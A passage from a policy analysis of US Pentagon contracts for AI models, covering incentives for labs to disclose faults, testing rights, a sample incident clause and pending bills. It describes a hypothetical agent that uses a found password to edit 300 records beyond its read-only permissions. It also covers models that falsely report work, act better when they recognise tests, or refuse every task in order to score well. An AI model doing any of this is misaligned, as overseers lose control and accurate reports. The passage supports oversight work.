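| The same, and the Pentagon pays for the search | 4.5 | 3 | Lab doesn't look |
| The same, plus a $6 million reward for reporting a serious fault | 2.7 | 3 | Lab looks |
| The same, with a $20 million reward | −1.5 | 3 | Lab looks, and profits from having faults |

Rewards therefore have to be between $5 million and $15 million. With a smaller reward, the lab has too little incentive to look for faults, and with a larger one, it earns more from a faulty model than from a sound one. A lab might also report one fault as three to collect more rewards.

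Requiring labs to search for failures is probably more reliable than rewarding them for disclosure. The Pentagon could refuse to accept a model until the lab had run an agreed list of tests and handed over every result, much as the Navy's SUBSAFE program requires evidence for submarine welds. The tests would need to be specific, such as "cut the video feed 1,000 times, at random moments," because a lab could satisfy "test for reliability" by running 1,000 easy prompts. The contract could also require a list of the tests that engineers proposed and managers rejected.

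### The right to test each new model

The Pentagon already tests new versions of Claude before using them. A standard contract term could let it do the same with every lab, get early access to each version, and rerun a sample of the lab's own tests. If this raised the chance of discovering a fault from 20% to 30%, the lab would still look for faults even if reporting one cost it up to 22.5% of the contract.

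Testers need information as well as access. Toh and Ayoub, writing for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, want the Pentagon to negotiate rights to the data it needs to audit commercial systems and monitor their risks. They warn against repeating the Pentagon's decision, early in the F-35 fighter program, to leave maintenance to the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. The Pentagon then struggled to oversee repairs and control costs.

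Labs release new models every few months, so a right to test them could become a formality or delay their use. A contract might give the Pentagon two weeks to test a new version, after which soldiers could use it for paperwork but not for targeting until longer tests were complete.

### A second supplier and protected staff

The threat to cancel is believable only if another lab's model is ready on the same platform, but having a replacement ready also makes it easy to drop a lab for reporting a fault. As a safeguard, the contract could require the program office to run the test that revealed the fault on the replacement model before moving any work. If the replacement has the same fault, the office gains nothing by switching. If it passes, soldiers get a better model, and the rival lab has earned the work by passing a test it might otherwise never have faced. The Pentagon would have to pay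 to keep two suppliers ready, and switching still wouldn't help if every model had the fault.

Another term could bar a lab from punishing employees who report faults to a named office outside the program. Federal law already protects defense contractors' employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing and danger, but it may not clearly cover reports of a deceptive model. The term should also specify what staff may share and with whom, since OpenAI and the three researchers it dismissed disagree about that kind of question.

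If this protection creates a 30% chance that someone will report a fault their managers have hidden, the total chance of exposure rises from 20% to 44%. The lab's average cost of hiding the fault then rises from $60 million to $132 million. Not looking for faults still costs $12 million, because staff can't leak a fault they haven't found. Protection for staff therefore works best alongside required tests.

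### A sample incident clause

A clause on incidents might read:

Under these terms, an incident is any occasion, in testing or in use, when the model (1) takes an action that its written permissions do not allow, or (2) tells a user that it has done, checked or observed something when it has not. The vendor must report an incident to the Pentagon's test office within 72 hours if it affected military systems or operations, and within seven days otherwise. Both periods start when an employee responsible for the model has good reason to believe the incident happened. The first report may be incomplete, and one report may cover repeated incidents with the same cause. Attempts that a safeguard blocked go into a monthly count. The government may not treat the report as evidence of poor performance, under the same contract or when choosing vendors for another. It may suspend the affected function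 until the vendor repairs the fault, and it may deduct up to 5% of the contract price. These protections lapse if the vendor misses the deadline, knowingly leaves out an important fact, reports only after the government has asked about the incident, or skipped a required test that would probably have revealed the fault.

Suppose the agent that sorts maintenance records for Army vehicles is allowed to read the records but not change them. On Monday it finds a stored password and edits 300 records to finish sooner. At 9 a.m. on Tuesday an engineer at the lab notices the edits in a log.

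The lab has until 9 a.m. on Friday to report. It doesn't yet know how many records are wrong, so it says so in the report and sends the number later. The Army suspends the agent and restores the records from a backup. Because the lab reported on time, it can lose at most $10 million on the $200 million contract. If its managers had waited three weeks for a full investigation, the lab would have lost that protection and perhaps the contract.

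The existing 72-hour cyber rule usually wouldn't apply if the agent did this on the Army's own network. The sample clause would apply, because it depends on the agent's permissions rather than on who owns the network. But the lab might never see the log on that network, so the company running the system would need the same duty to report.

The clause depends on carefully written permissions. If the agent is permitted simply to "assist with maintenance," almost any edit is allowed. If its access is "read only," edits are an incident even if a sergeant has told it to do whatever it takes. That seems right, since an incident report helps the Army without assigning blame.

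The second part of the definition avoids arguments about whether a model meant to deceive anyone. It covers an agent that falsely claims to have checked every record and a drone model that reports a vehicle it hasn't detected. It would miss a model that slants its advice but stays within its permissions and makes no false statements about its work.

### Whether a contract can specify alignment

The simplest term would be that the model "shall be aligned," but alignment depends on what developers and users intend, and these may differ. If Claude declines a military request because of how Anthropic trained it, Anthropic could call the refusal aligned while an officer calls it misaligned. A lab that can't tell whether it is in breach doesn't know what to report, and an official who dislikes a vendor could accuse it of breach over almost anything.

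A measurable term would be narrower. For example, it could limit the model to acting outside its written permissions in at most one in 1,000 tasks on an agreed test.

If the Pentagon runs 3,000 tasks and accepts only a perfect score, a model that breaks the rules once per 1,000 tasks has about a 5% chance of passing, but a model that breaks them a tenth as often would still fail about a quarter of the time. With 6,300 tasks and two violations allowed, the worse model still has about a 5% chance of passing, while the safer one fails only about 3% of the time. The longer test is fairer to good vendors, though it costs more.

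Once a contract depends on a score, a lab has several ways to raise the score without making the model much safer:

- It can train on the test tasks, or on close copies, so that the model learns to respect permissions in those situations only.
- It can submit many versions. If each unsafe version has an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one of 20 will pass about 64% of the time.
- It can make the model timid. A model that refuses every task never exceeds its permissions.
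- It can train a model that recognizes tests and behaves better in them, perhaps without intending to.

The last problem may be the hardest. In peralice's small experiment, Fable 5.2 would probably have passed a test that looked like a benchmark if the limit were 10%, even though it took forbidden shortcuts in a third of similar tasks.

The Pentagon could keep most of the test tasks secret, replace them often, limit the number of attempts and require the model to complete a minimum share of the work. The best check would be to compare the test score with a random sample of logs from real use. If a model exceeds its permissions in 1 of every 1,000 test tasks but 1 of every 50 real tasks, the Pentagon should trust the logs. It would have to inspect many of these logs itself, because labs can't see what happens on some military networks.

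A contract can specify some alignment failures, mainly those that leave a record, such as an edit or a false statement about work done. For other failures, it can require the lab to search in agreed ways and report what it finds. These terms fall short of a promise of alignment, which no lab could honestly make at present.

### Proposals in Congress

A Senate bill from October 2026, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, would require some of this reporting. Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the bill, which would give the defense secretary 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to some other conditions (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

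Those companies would have to describe their security practices, disclose who has access to their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and report past cases of a model evading safeguards or acting without being prompted. They would have 72 hours to report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report serious vulnerabilities or worrying behavior. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still accurate and complete.

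Banks presents the bill mainly as a defense against spies. Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* reports his concern about Chinese nationals working in the labs. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails."

The $100 million threshold could cause confusion, since the announced ceiling of OpenAI's 2025 agreement is above it but the value HigherGov lists is far below it. The seven-day deadline is generous, because the seven days start only when the company discovers that the problem is material, and the company could spend weeks deciding whether it is.

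Gillibrand's earlier bill is stricter on that point. Under the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), the seven days would start once a lab discovered behavior that a reasonable person would consider probably material, or that the Pentagon had listed in its guidance. Reportable behavior includes deception and "unauthorized autonomous action." The bill covers any "other agreement" as well as ordinary contracts, so it should reach other transaction agreements. It also requires realistic testing before the military uses AI for high-risk purposes such as targeting. Gillibrand introduced the bill on June 2, and it went to the Armed Services Committee (official print, U.S. Senate, *S. 4656*, 2026).

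The June bill would protect trade secrets in a lab's report but wouldn't protect the lab from losing its contract. It would even send the report to the contracting officer. It includes no penalty for failing to report, no protection for staff and no measurable limit on misbehavior. In the model, a duty to report without protection from contract loss can leave a lab better off not looking for misbehavior.

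In June, Representative Ronny Jackson proposed a much weaker measure in the House. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have the Pentagon issue guidance on insider threats, and it states that no company has to follow that guidance.

Congress could also use the defense authorization act for 2027. The Senate's version had more than a dozen AI provisions, according to Field. A vote to begin debating it failed on July 14, with 50 in favor and 46 against (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) notes that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, but only a committee had approved the Senate's.

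The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is a later text, dated December 8, 2026. It provides for a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. It had no bill number yet, so neither chamber had voted on it.

Four headings in its research and testing title are relevant. Section 212 covers deputy directors for the operational test office and the availability of the office's annual reports, which had disappeared from its website. Section 217 covers a repository of test resources and regional test hubs. Section 218 would improve an "alternative test and evaluation pathway," and its effect depends largely on whether that pathway relies on vendors to test their own products. Section 234 is a pilot program for automated tools that protect the data in AI systems. A reporting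 duty for vendors would more naturally go in the acquisition title, where Jackson wanted his amendment, so these headings don't show whether one survived the negotiations.

Industry has lobbied hard on other parts of the act. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) opposed limits on defense contractors' share buybacks and dividends, as well as broad default government rights to contractors' technical data. Such data rights matter for testing because they could help the Pentagon inspect what it buys. But according to Field, the Senate's version covers only noncommercial products, so a lab's ordinary commercial model would probably not be covered.

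Outside researchers want more than the bills would provide. Toh and Ayoub recommend a larger operational test office that examines more AI programs and publishes its results each year, and they want Congress to write the government's AI risk rules into law. In his 2024 paper for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Schoemaker recommended putting AI incident reporting into federal contracts, as the sample clause does. None of these recommendations would by itself stop an official from punishing a lab for its report.

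### The case against governing by contract

Tillipman argues that contracts can't replace public law. A contract binds only its signatories, who can rewrite it without public debate, as OpenAI and the Pentagon did when they added the surveillance limit. In practice, the government interprets the terms while an operation is under way, and any remedy for the vendor comes months or years later. The vendor may not even be able to withdraw. She cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used its powers to keep the model until it had a replacement.

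Her argument is mainly about limits on what the government does with a model. A duty to report faults is different because the vendor owes it to the government, which can enforce it by withholding payment. But the promise not to punish a vendor for reporting binds the government, so her objection fully applies to it. A lab that lost its renewal after an honest report would have to prove much later that the report was the reason, and it might win only money. That promise should therefore be in a statute, while contracts could contain details that change with each model, such as the list of tests. A statute could also cover labs that don't sell to the Pentagon.

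A buyer that prioritizes speed may not enforce safety terms, and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could waive any that aren't set by law. Toh and Ayoub would allow waivers of AI safeguards only for specific and serious national security reasons, for no more than a year, and with a plan to comply. Gillibrand's June bill would require the Pentagon to notify Congress of an incident within seven days of a lab's first report. These measures would make neglect more visible, but they wouldn't make a hurried program office care about it.

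Secrecy makes enforcement harder to check. Toh and Ayoub note that companies have used intellectual property law and confidentiality agreements to make agencies withhold information, and that the public is usually the last to learn of a failure. The White House's safety talks with AI firms in August were also secret, and Tucker reported that lawmakers criticized its approach as "ad-hoc." The Senate's version of the authorization act would require other transaction agreements to be publicly reported as other contracts are, which would at least show which companies were selling what.

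A lab is more willing to report a fault if its commercial customers won't hear about it. The Pentagon could give full reports to its inspector general and to Congress, and publish only yearly totals. With three or four labs on a platform, outsiders might still guess whose faults they were, so delaying publication by a year or two would help.

Strict terms could also drive vendors away. The Chamber warned that the buyback limits might force some companies out of defense work, but it didn't estimate how many would leave, and it has an interest in looser rules. The prospect of harsh treatment didn't deter the eight companies that agreed in May to put their AI on classified networks, about two months after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. However, those agreements may not have required much costly testing.

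The risk is greatest for small contracts. No lab would willingly spend $3 million on required tests to keep a $2 million contract, so the Pentagon would have to pay for the tests. The Senate proposed similar help for cybersecurity, with grants for small businesses and new entrants that seek certification. A start-up selling its first model to the Army would need that help more than Google would.
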